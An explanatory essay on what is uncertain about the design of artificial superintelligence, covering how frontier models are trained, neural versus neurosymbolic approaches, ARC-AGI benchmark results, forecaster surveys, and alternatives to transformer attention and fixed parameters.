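# What is uncertain about the design of artificial superintelligence: neural networks, pretraining and the precision of its capabilities

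## What has to be assumed when people forecast superintelligence?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters usually expect first, is an AI system about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Researchers define both terms in different ways. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a goal for the coming decade, and there is a growing literature on how quickly AI might advance from AGI to ASI.

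Nobody has built an artificial superintelligence (ASI), so forecasters usually base their assumptions about its design on today's large language models. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long survey from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether ASI will be a neural network, whether large-scale pretraining will play an important part in making it, and precisely what capabilities it will have. They think forecasters can still state reasonable assumptions and reason from them. It is hard to see what those assumptions imply without some idea of how engineers make a model now.

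### How engineers make a frontier model

The companies with the strongest models disclose little about their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists this as one of the main gaps in the evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes more. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a model that the company estimated was three to six months behind the best closed models, close enough to use as a worked example.

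A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on very many numbers, its parameters. Most of them are weights on the connections between simple units, which engineers arrange in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers arriving from the layer below by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

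The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Only about 49 billion are active at a time, because engineers divided parts of the network into "experts" and a routing rule picks a few for each piece of text. The parameters are all numbers that start out random, so an untrained network produces noise.

Older AI programs worked quite differently. In the 1970s, as the AI news site Transformer recounts in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules. Whatever the doctors could not put into words stayed out of the program. With a neural network, nobody writes the rules. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and a general procedure called gradient descent reduces it. Calculus gives, for every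 parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and then all the parameters move a small step that way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this update on many batches of data. Because no person chose the final value of any parameter, nobody can learn what the system can do by reading its parameters, as they could with a specification.

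Most leading models arrange their units in a design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention step then estimates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds information from the relevant ones. For example, it can add information about a noun to the pronoun that stands for it. Further units process the result, and the cycle repeats through many layers. In the plain version, the attention step compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's engineers reduced this work by compressing the stored record of earlier tokens. With a million tokens of text, the larger model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of the memory for that record.

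Training begins with large-scale pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human-made data. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 if the network gave that token a probability of one in four, and 0.69 if it gave one in two. DeepSeek pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. Such runs take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. Pretraining uses far more tokens than all the later stages combined. For the 688-billion-parameter model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it accounted for about 8.2 trillion of the roughly 8.5 trillion training tokens. However, token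 counts are a poor guide to what each stage adds to the finished system, and the balance between the stages is shifting.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded outcomes more likely. The reward may be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and tool use, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs, a technique called distillation.

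After training, the parameters stop changing. Transformer describes them as "frozen in time". What a user tells the model is part of the text it is currently processing, and does not change the parameters unless the developer runs another round of training. Genewein and colleagues describe continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience after deployment, as still an open problem.

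A frozen model can still do better by working longer. Developers train it to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the computation this takes is called test-time compute. The smaller of DeepSeek's two models has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the larger one's total, yet it achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when it was allowed to reason for longer. It remained behind on tests of knowledge and on harder tasks that require tools, so the extra reasoning made up for only part of the difference in size. Genewein and colleagues also see limited room for improvement from test-time compute, since performance levels off fairly quickly as the extra computation grows.

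Finally, developers add software that gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a way to run code, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. People call the model and this software together an agent. A forecaster who speaks of "a system like today's" could mean the base model, the post-trained model or the agent, and these differ a good deal in what they can do.

### Two senses of precision

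The first two of the three uncertainties are about how ASI will be built. Someone could expect ASI to be a neural network but not to need large-scale pretraining, for example because they expect it to learn mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds. An ASI that needs large-scale pretraining but isn't a neural network is harder to picture, though not contradictory.

The third matter, the precision of ASI's capabilities, covers two questions. The first is how exactly forecasters can specify in advance what the system will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues ask whether ASI will cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics, and they answer that nobody can say today. The second is how accurately the system would perform. It may do very well on average and still invent a fact in one of every hundred answers.

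How precisely people can describe an AI system's capabilities can differ from how accurately the system performs. In July 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, an imperfect performance that can be stated exactly. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played very accurately, but people had a poor specification of what it could do. Expert commentators had not foreseen anything like its 37th move in the second game, which turned out to be highly effective.

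The two senses are easy to confuse. Our inability to say precisely what a superintelligence could do reflects our own ignorance, and is no reason to expect the system to be sloppy. We could also expect near-perfect work from it without knowing which work it will do.

### Evolution, paradigm shift and the four pathways

How much forecasters can infer about superintelligence from present models depends on how much the design changes. Genewein and colleagues describe the present paradigm as pretraining a large transformer to predict data, followed by some reinforcement learning and simple uses of test-time compute. Developers could evolve this paradigm by adding a training stage, a longer reasoning phase, a retrieval system or more tools while keeping the core. In a paradigm shift, they would replace something central, either the architecture or the way the system learns.

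According to the survey, purely scaling pretrained transformers will not be enough for AGI, let alone ASI, but nobody relies on pure scaling any more, and additions to the present recipe may lead smoothly to AGI and beyond. The survey also lists faults that might force a break from that recipe, especially faults that would rule out learning from a large, ready-made dataset. One is fabrication, which arises because the training text isn't labelled to show what is truly uncertain. Another is that a system that learns to act by reading about other people's actions may draw false conclusions about cause and effect. Each of these faults has eased somewhat in newer models, but the survey leaves open whether they will keep easing.

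The line between evolution and paradigm shift is blurry. DeepSeek's compressed attention is clearly evolution, because the model remains a transformer. Genewein and colleagues classify designs such as Mamba, which avoid the quadratic growth in computation that attention requires as sequences get longer, as paradigm shifts. But a Mamba model is still a neural network, and engineers can still pretrain it to predict text. The first two assumptions can therefore hold even after a paradigm shift in architecture, so a forecast of "no paradigm shift" is vague unless the forecaster specifies which part will stay the same.

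A paradigm shift is one of four pathways from AGI to ASI in the survey:

- Scaling continues. Developers use more computation, larger models and more data, as they have for the past decade. How extra scale turns into particular abilities is unclear.
- Researchers find a new paradigm, perhaps one that needs far less data or energy. Its costs and obstacles would be new as well.
- Superintelligence arises from a collective. Many AGI-level agents divide up problems, as the staff of a research institute do, and the group outperforms any member. Nobody yet knows for which kinds of problem this works, or how the groups should organise themselves.
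- AI systems improve AI. The revised version of the survey separates three mechanisms: better code and hardware designs, reusable products such as data and tools that make later systems more capable, and a division of labour that frees resources for further growth. The process could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

The pathways do not exclude one another, and progress on one may speed up the rest. They differ sharply in what a forecaster can do with them. Only scaling, in the survey's view, allows anyone to fit a model to past data. Researchers have trained many networks of different sizes and recorded the results, and the loss has often followed an approximate power law:

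L(C) = aC^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would multiply the loss by about 0.89, and researchers could calculate the loss of a network that nobody has trained yet. Such extrapolations have worked remarkably well within a single family of models but have failed in other settings. Strong recursive improvement has no historical precedent from which to estimate the constants. For collectives, the survey calls for "multi-agent scaling laws", which researchers have yet to work out. It describes predicting paradigm shifts as close to impossible, because the thing to be measured does not exist yet.

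Scaling is the natural pathway to model because it is the one with data. This tends to bias numerical forecasts toward scaling, whether or not ASI would come that way. Genewein and colleagues suggest that, if money or data runs short, later progress may come mainly from groups of agents and from recursive improvement, where forecasters have no curves to extrapolate. Even on the scaling path, a power law for a network's loss is not enough by itself to predict whether the network will be able to design a drug.

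### Predictions, working assumptions and conditions

Statements about the design of ASI enter forecasts in three roles, and the same sentence can play any of them.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, made one when he said, as quoted in Transformer, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). What he was ruling out depends heavily on how "just" is read, because much besides scaling now goes into these systems.

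A working assumption is a claim that a forecaster adopts in order to reason further, while stating its grounds and probability and remaining open to revising it. Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They use this figure when discussing the worry that research gets harder over time. By one estimate, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. At tenfold growth, a laboratory that ran artificial researchers on its computers could multiply their number by 18 in about 15 months at the same cost. They acknowledge that the true growth rate for this purpose is somewhat lower, since part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending. At threefold growth, the same increase would take a little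 over two and a half years.

A forecast can rest on a condition, the "if" part of a conditional statement, that the forecaster does not believe. In the survey's example, if individual AI systems level off near human ability while effective compute keeps growing, it becomes possible to run perhaps millions of AGI-level systems within a few years. The survey does not claim that AI will level off there. Someone who is sure it won't can still accept the conditional, and a plateau at some other level would not refute it. Readers misrepresent the forecast if they repeat the part about millions of artificial workers within a few years but leave out the condition.

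## Will superintelligence be built from neural networks?

A forecaster whose working assumption is that superintelligence will be a neural network has to say what would count as one, because hardly any leading system consists only of a network. An agent that writes a Python program, runs it and reads the result uses both a network and a Python interpreter, which follows exact rules that were not learned. Two people can agree completely about how such a system works and still disagree about whether it is "a neural network". Much of the dispute about whether superintelligence will be a neural network is over this definition.

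### What would count

*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous forum post, claims that no system will ever be both deep learning and a superintelligence ("DL ∩ ASI = ∅"). Deep learning usually means training neural networks with many layers. As a rule of thumb, the post counts an architecture as deep learning if it has a very large number of parameters (at least millions) that start out random, sit in largely uniform layers and change through a simple algorithm such as backpropagation, the standard method of computing the gradients used in training.

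The post makes two predictions. The weak thesis is that deep learning, including architectures nobody has invented yet, won't be enough to create a superintelligence. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence won't contain any deep learning. The strong thesis would be false if that system used even a few neural network layers to clean up camera images, but not if deep learning had only helped design its hardware. The post also sets an unusually high bar for superintelligence, with feats such as launching intergalactic colony ships at 90% of the speed of light.

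There is a lot of room between the two theses. Much of it belongs to combinations of networks with symbolic AI, the older approach based on hand-written rules. Systems come in roughly four grades:

- A network alone. Everything between the question and the answer happens in learned parameters.
- A network using exact tools. The network decides what to do, and calls a calculator, a programming language or a proof checker when a step has to be exact.
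- A hybrid with a symbolic core. Hand-written search or logic runs the process, and networks supply judgments to it. The chess program Stockfish pairs a network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.
- No network at all.

Someone who expects a hybrid accepts the weak thesis and rejects the strong one. One commenter on the post gave the strong thesis a probability below 15%, but could not estimate the weak thesis's probability without knowing how much other machinery the definition allows. Another commenter claimed that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, because all such systems must adjust large networks of interactions. Under that definition, the assumption can hardly be false, so it doesn't help forecasters.

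A better definition counts a system as based on neural networks if most of its ability to handle new problems lies in a neural network's trained parameters. A language model with a calculator clearly qualifies, because the calculator only prevents some arithmetic mistakes and the system's other abilities come from the model. Stockfish, a chess program, is a borderline case because it was already strong before its developers added a network.

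### The case for neural networks

The best-known argument is Sutton's in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. During a single research project the available computation barely changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to make progress. Over a slightly longer period computation becomes much cheaper, and simple methods that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, where a program using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that encoded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

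These cases are weaker evidence for neural networks than people often assume. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, hardly learned at all. The speech systems that won in the 1970s used hidden Markov models, which are statistical but not neural networks. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, and neither requires a neural network. His essay is a good argument against hand-coding a superintelligence's knowledge, but it supports using neural networks only if they are the best way to use computation for learning.

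The evidence for that addition is the record of neural networks since 2012, when AlexNet showed how much scale could improve image recognition. Neural networks have since become the dominant approach to speech, Go, image generation and language. Although critical of the approach, Sublime (2024) traced modern game-playing programs, image generators and chatbots to the same branch of AI in *The AI Race*, and expected deep learning to dominate the field for decades.

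But a method's dominance has misled people before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and The New York Times expected it to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, hand-coded rules had displaced it. Anyone extrapolating from the leading method then would have chosen hand-coded rules, which neural networks later overtook. The record of neural networks is stronger today because it covers many more tasks and because performance has kept rising with scale, but it still comes only from systems below superintelligence.

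Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. The brain shows that a neural network can reach human-level intelligence, but not that a network is needed to go further. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion without one. The brain is also not deep learning by the rule of thumb above, and nobody has shown that neurons learn by backpropagation. Alexander grants that the brain and deep learning aren't exactly analogous, but thinks deep learning is still a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on a computer.

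Existing investment also favors neural networks. According to Sublime, they took off in the early 2010s, when graphics chips made large amounts of computation cheap. Companies have since built their hardware and their staff's skills around training them, so a rival method that needed different chips and people would start at a large disadvantage. Alexander adds that laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling the present one still works.

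But investment predicts what people will try first, not what will succeed, and it may not hold back a good rival for long. Alexander expects that any laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly supply it with computation on the scale of today's models. To guess when such a method might come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. In its simplest form, if something has lasted s years, the probability that it lasts at least t more is

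P = s / (s + t)

He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so s is 16. That gives a 50% chance that an equally revolutionary advance is more than 16 years away, and about a 25% chance that it comes within five years. These figures are very rough because the rule uses only age. They also overstate the chance that neural networks will be replaced, because the next revolution could easily be another kind of network, as the transformer was.

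### What universal approximation proves

People sometimes claim a shortcut past all these premises: mathematicians have proved that neural networks can compute anything, so they can compute superintelligence. The universal approximation theorem is narrower than that. In a common version, take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any error ε above zero. Then for a suitable non-linear function φ there is a network with one layer of N units,

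g(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N)

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that any realistic amount of data would identify them. N can also be absurdly large. If the network in effect memorised f on a grid with ten steps for each of 100 inputs, it would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰ cells, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside K, and a superintelligence would have to perform well in new situations. Ordinary polynomials have the same approximation property, so the property gives no reason to expect superintelligence to be built from neural networks rather than polynomials.

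In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) reasonably objects that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction, and concludes that present neural-network paradigms cannot produce AGI at any scale. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because the theorem's failure to establish that neural networks can produce AGI is not evidence that it is impossible.

### Sublime on the limits of the architecture

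Sublime makes the most specific technical case against neural networks. He defines AGI as an agent that would far surpass the brightest humans, so his conclusion is about superintelligence. He gives four reasons for thinking deep networks are poor candidates, and some have held up better than others.

His first objection is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, so it can only handle what its designers connected it to, and changing those layers means training again from scratch. Text is a much more general interface than this suggests. A model that reads and writes text can operate a browser, run code and solve puzzles made of coloured grids without any new input layer. New architectures do usually need a new training run, but laboratories already pay for one with each generation of models.

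Sublime also argues that training needs an objective that can be differentiated, and that many tasks don't have one. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem. If the model gives an answer a with probability p(a) and receives a reward R, a standard estimate of the gradient is

∇J = E[R · ∇log p(a)]

where J is the average reward and E means an average over the model's attempts. R appears only as a number that multiplies something else, so nobody has to differentiate it. It can be a win at Go or a passed software test. Somebody still has to be able to score the attempt, and for tasks such as good long-term policy advice this part of the objection stands.

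A third argument is that learning has a ceiling. Sublime reasons that, for a fixed architecture and a fixed problem, the benefit of further examples must shrink towards zero, so repeated rounds of self-training cannot produce an explosion of intelligence. That may be right, but the argument doesn't establish how high the ceiling is. In his own example, the Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 200 million games against itself in 40 days and surpassed every human player before any levelling off in its progress. Developers can also change the architecture.

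Finally, he says that gradient-based learning has no place for hard rules and symbols. This is mostly true of what happens inside a network, but it matters less once the network can write a program for a computer to run exactly.

### Marcus and the hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need" and point to large models' continuing trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. Marcus now thinks events have proved him right. His main example, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component that he describes as largely one big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points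 and twelve levels of nesting. He also counts the mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as neurosymbolic, along with any chatbot that runs code.

Marcus is right that agents like Claude Code are not pure networks. But nearly all software contains if-then rules, so finding some inside an agent doesn't show how much of its ability comes from them. Claude Code could not write a program without its network, but the network could still write one without the rule-based loop around it, though less conveniently and reliably. Claude Code therefore belongs with networks that use exact tools, not with the classical AI that Marcus invokes, which put the knowledge and the reasoning into the rules.

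Experiments that compare hybrids with networks on the same task provide better evidence for hybrids. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes the work of Jiayuan Mao, who used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and still reached 92% with a hundredth. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports another comparison, in which a hybrid used nearly 100 times less energy. He concedes that its makers built it for one purpose and that a general system would have to work out what each task requires.

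That concession matters a great deal for superintelligence because people supplied the symbols, and attempts to supply them for everything have had poor results. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, has written down more than 25 million common-sense axioms, such as that a daughter is a child, and has not produced general intelligence. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics like this is "almost surely a bad idea", though she favours symbols where they help. In the same article, Sutton called adding a manually crafted symbolic element "probably a mistake". Mao hopes for systems that invent their own symbols, which would avoid Sutton's objection because the symbols would be learned.

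### Chollet, program synthesis and the ARC tests

François Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems for which nobody designed or trained it. He built a test for this ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which consists of small puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and ordinary people can solve the puzzles without training.

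A natural way to solve such a puzzle is program synthesis, which means searching through possible programs until one reproduces all the examples. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), symbolic searches through hand-made programming languages led the field in the early years, although every documented approach scored below 20%. Researchers then began using language models to guide the search, and scores rose quickly.

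The figures below up to December 2025 come from that survey and from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*. Later figures come from three publications of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests: *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments where the solver must explore and work out the goal.

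| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | Symbolic program search | ARC-AGI-1 | below 20% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, with massive search | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% |
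| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context features | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

Chollet and colleagues attribute the progress of 2025 to what they call the refinement loop. A system proposes a program, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it and repeats. The program can be Python code, instructions in English or the weights of a network. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, improves its answer in up to 16 steps and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters, too few to count as deep learning by the forum post's rule of thumb. It starts from random values and trains on a single puzzle, using gradient descent with no branching search. It scored 20%.

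Program synthesis is therefore not an alternative to neural networks. A network can guide the search, and it can also be the program.

Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that a model's reasoning still depends on how well its training data cover the subject, which they say is not true of people, and that AGI needs new ideas, such as a way to separate knowledge from reasoning. The ARC-AGI-3 scores of September 2026 make this view harder to defend but don't refute it. Chollet and colleagues had already warned that models can overfit to a style of puzzle even when the test questions stay secret, and outsiders don't know what new ideas went into GPT-6 Astra.

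*Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) recounts an interview in which Chollet compared the search in OpenAI's early reasoning models to brute force over a well-constrained space. The paper argues that if guided program search is a real breakthrough, the computation needed should eventually fall by orders of magnitude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at 52 cents a task. That result is hard to reconcile with brute force, although practice on similar puzzles could explain some of it.

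### Do the successes vindicate networks alone?

The ARC results show that the software around a network can greatly improve its score. Poetiq, an outside company, wrote the refinement software that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the test used context-management features designed by OpenAI. These additions organise the network's input and give it further attempts. Neither is a classical symbolic reasoner, and the network still has to come up with the solution.

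The advantage also tends not to last. Within weeks of the Poetiq result, GPT-5.2 Pro matched it without that software and at about half the cost. Chollet and colleagues had predicted that developers would move such loops behind the interface of their commercial models. Nobody outside OpenAI can see what else runs behind GPT-5.2 Pro's interface, so it is difficult to credit the network alone.

The same has happened in mathematics. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The checker is purely symbolic and cannot find proofs, so a neural network does that. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. The models that solved five of six a year later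 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a formal system wasn't necessary for finding them. It is still the better way to be certain that a proof is right, which is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to use one.

On balance, the results of 2025 and 2026 favour networks that use exact tools. They count against the claim that a network must do everything itself, which few people now make, and give little support to a symbolic core for general problems. The strong thesis has the least support. Even two prominent sceptics do not predict a superintelligence without networks. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use a kind of deep learning other than language models, and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

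### What forecasters expect

Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median answer of 95% and a mean of 84.8% from 267 forecasters in about October 2024, a date estimated from the news items displayed beside it. About a month later, the median and number of forecasters were the same and the mean was 85.1%. Both sets of figures are about two years old and predate everything in the table above except the early symbolic searches.

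A median of 95% means that at least half the forecasters answered 95% or more. The upper half therefore averages between 95% and 100%, so the lower half must average between about 70% and 75% to give an overall mean of 84.8%. Many distributions would fit, such as 85% of forecasters answering 95% and the other 15% answering about 27%. The median would be 95% however low that minority's answers were, so a figure nearer 85% is a better starting point for someone who wants to allow for the dissenters.

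The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the Metaculus median, because a researcher who expects a new kind of network, or a network with a lot of symbolic machinery attached, can doubt that scaling will be enough and still answer 95% to Barnett's question.

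Barnett asked about AGI, so the figure shouldn't be applied to superintelligence unchanged. One commenter on the 2023 forum post expected humans to build only AGIs, which would then build the superintelligence. On that view, the question is what design an AI made by machine learning would choose for its successor. Human investment in chips and training skills would matter less to that choice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning and, if it is, an 80% chance that the first superintelligence will be too. The overall chance that the first superintelligence will be based on deep learning is then between 76% and 81%, depending on what happens in the 5% of cases where the first AGI is not.

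## If it is a neural network, will it resemble today's language models?

Today's language models pass information between tokens by attention, keep their parameters fixed after training, do their longer reasoning in text, and learn mainly by predicting the next token. Researchers are trying to replace each of these, mostly independently of the others. A superintelligence could therefore be a neural network with only some of these features.

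### Cheaper ways to read a long text

Attention is expensive because every token consults every earlier one. For each token t, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query q (what the token is looking for), a key k (what it can be found by) and a value v (what it passes on). Leaving out a scaling constant, the output is a weighted average of the values so far:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢvᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ)

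The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and a text of T tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs 500,500 comparisons and one of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001,000, so doubling the length almost exactly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to store every key and value. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this storage at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model reading a million tokens.

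Linear attention avoids this by dropping the exponential and the division. The sum can then be rearranged:

Σᵢ (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ

The part in brackets is a table of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. The model adds one term to it for each new token and can then discard the token, so twice the text takes only twice the work. State-space models such as Mamba use a more general rule:

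hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the new input, h is the running memory, y is the output, and the matrix A controls how much of the old memory is kept. *Priming* (2026) points out that if A leaves the memory unchanged and B is chosen suitably, the rule reduces to linear attention.

The drawback is that a memory of fixed size can't hold everything. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reported that an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model with 1.4 billion in tests of recalling something mentioned earlier in the prompt.

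Developers have therefore turned to hybrids. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the open models Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 all keep full attention in a minority of layers. Their other layers use less compute, through either linear attention or attention limited to a window of recent tokens. Models that replace attention completely, such as Mamba, are still relatively small, at under 15 billion parameters. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces a circuit in which linear attention determines what information to look for and full attention retrieves it, so the linear-attention layers in a hybrid do more than compress earlier tokens.

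A hybrid that keeps full attention in a quarter of its layers cuts the quadratic part of the work by three quarters, but that part still quadruples when the text doubles. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that nobody can compute attention fundamentally faster unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The proof doesn't rule out models that use less attention. The conjecture may also be false. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. If one of them is correct, the stronger hypothesis is false too and the proof no longer rules out a faster algorithm, although nobody would automatically have one.

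### Learning that lasts

Continual learning would be a bigger change. Developers can't just keep training a deployed model on whatever it encounters, because the same parameters serve many skills and an update that helps with a new task can damage old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

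L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θ* stands for the old parameter values, F estimates how much the old skills depend on each parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can then move unimportant parameters freely and important ones only a little. The trouble is that fewer and fewer parameters remain free as the skills accumulate.

Other researchers add a separate long-term memory that the model updates while people use it. *The Post-Transformer Era*, a Substack essay, describes one such design, which its developers had demonstrated at about 1.3 billion parameters. Researchers still haven't solved how the model should select what to keep.

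The easiest approach is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and have the agent save notes that it can search later. Genewein and colleagues say that some people already call this continual learning in the widest sense, and that adding useful material to a model's context is a very potent way to improve it. A note can record that a company's software fails under a particular setting, but it is much less clear that notes can replace the intuition a person gains from working in a new branch of mathematics for a year. If they can, a superintelligence could have frozen parameters and look a lot like today's agents.

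### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer with 60 layers gives each token 60 rounds of processing, however hard the problem is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer of fixed depth, with realistic limits on the precision of its numbers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has to answer in a single pass. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, where the gates can take majority votes and their number grows no faster than some power of the input length.

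TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, but most complexity theorists believe, without a proof, that it excludes some problems in which each step depends on the one before. One example is working out the final order of five cups after thousands of shuffles. A person can do this by updating the order after each shuffle. If the theorists are right, no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for sequences of every length.

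Writing out intermediate steps gets around the limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, and its next pass reads that line and applies one more shuffle, so the number of steps it can do in sequence grows with the amount it writes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for this kind of tracking. If the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of "efficient".

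As with universal approximation, this shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Still, fixed depth is a weak reason to expect a new architecture, because leading models already write out their reasoning. Switching to Mamba wouldn't help with this limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that state-space models like Mamba are also confined to TC⁰ in a single pass.

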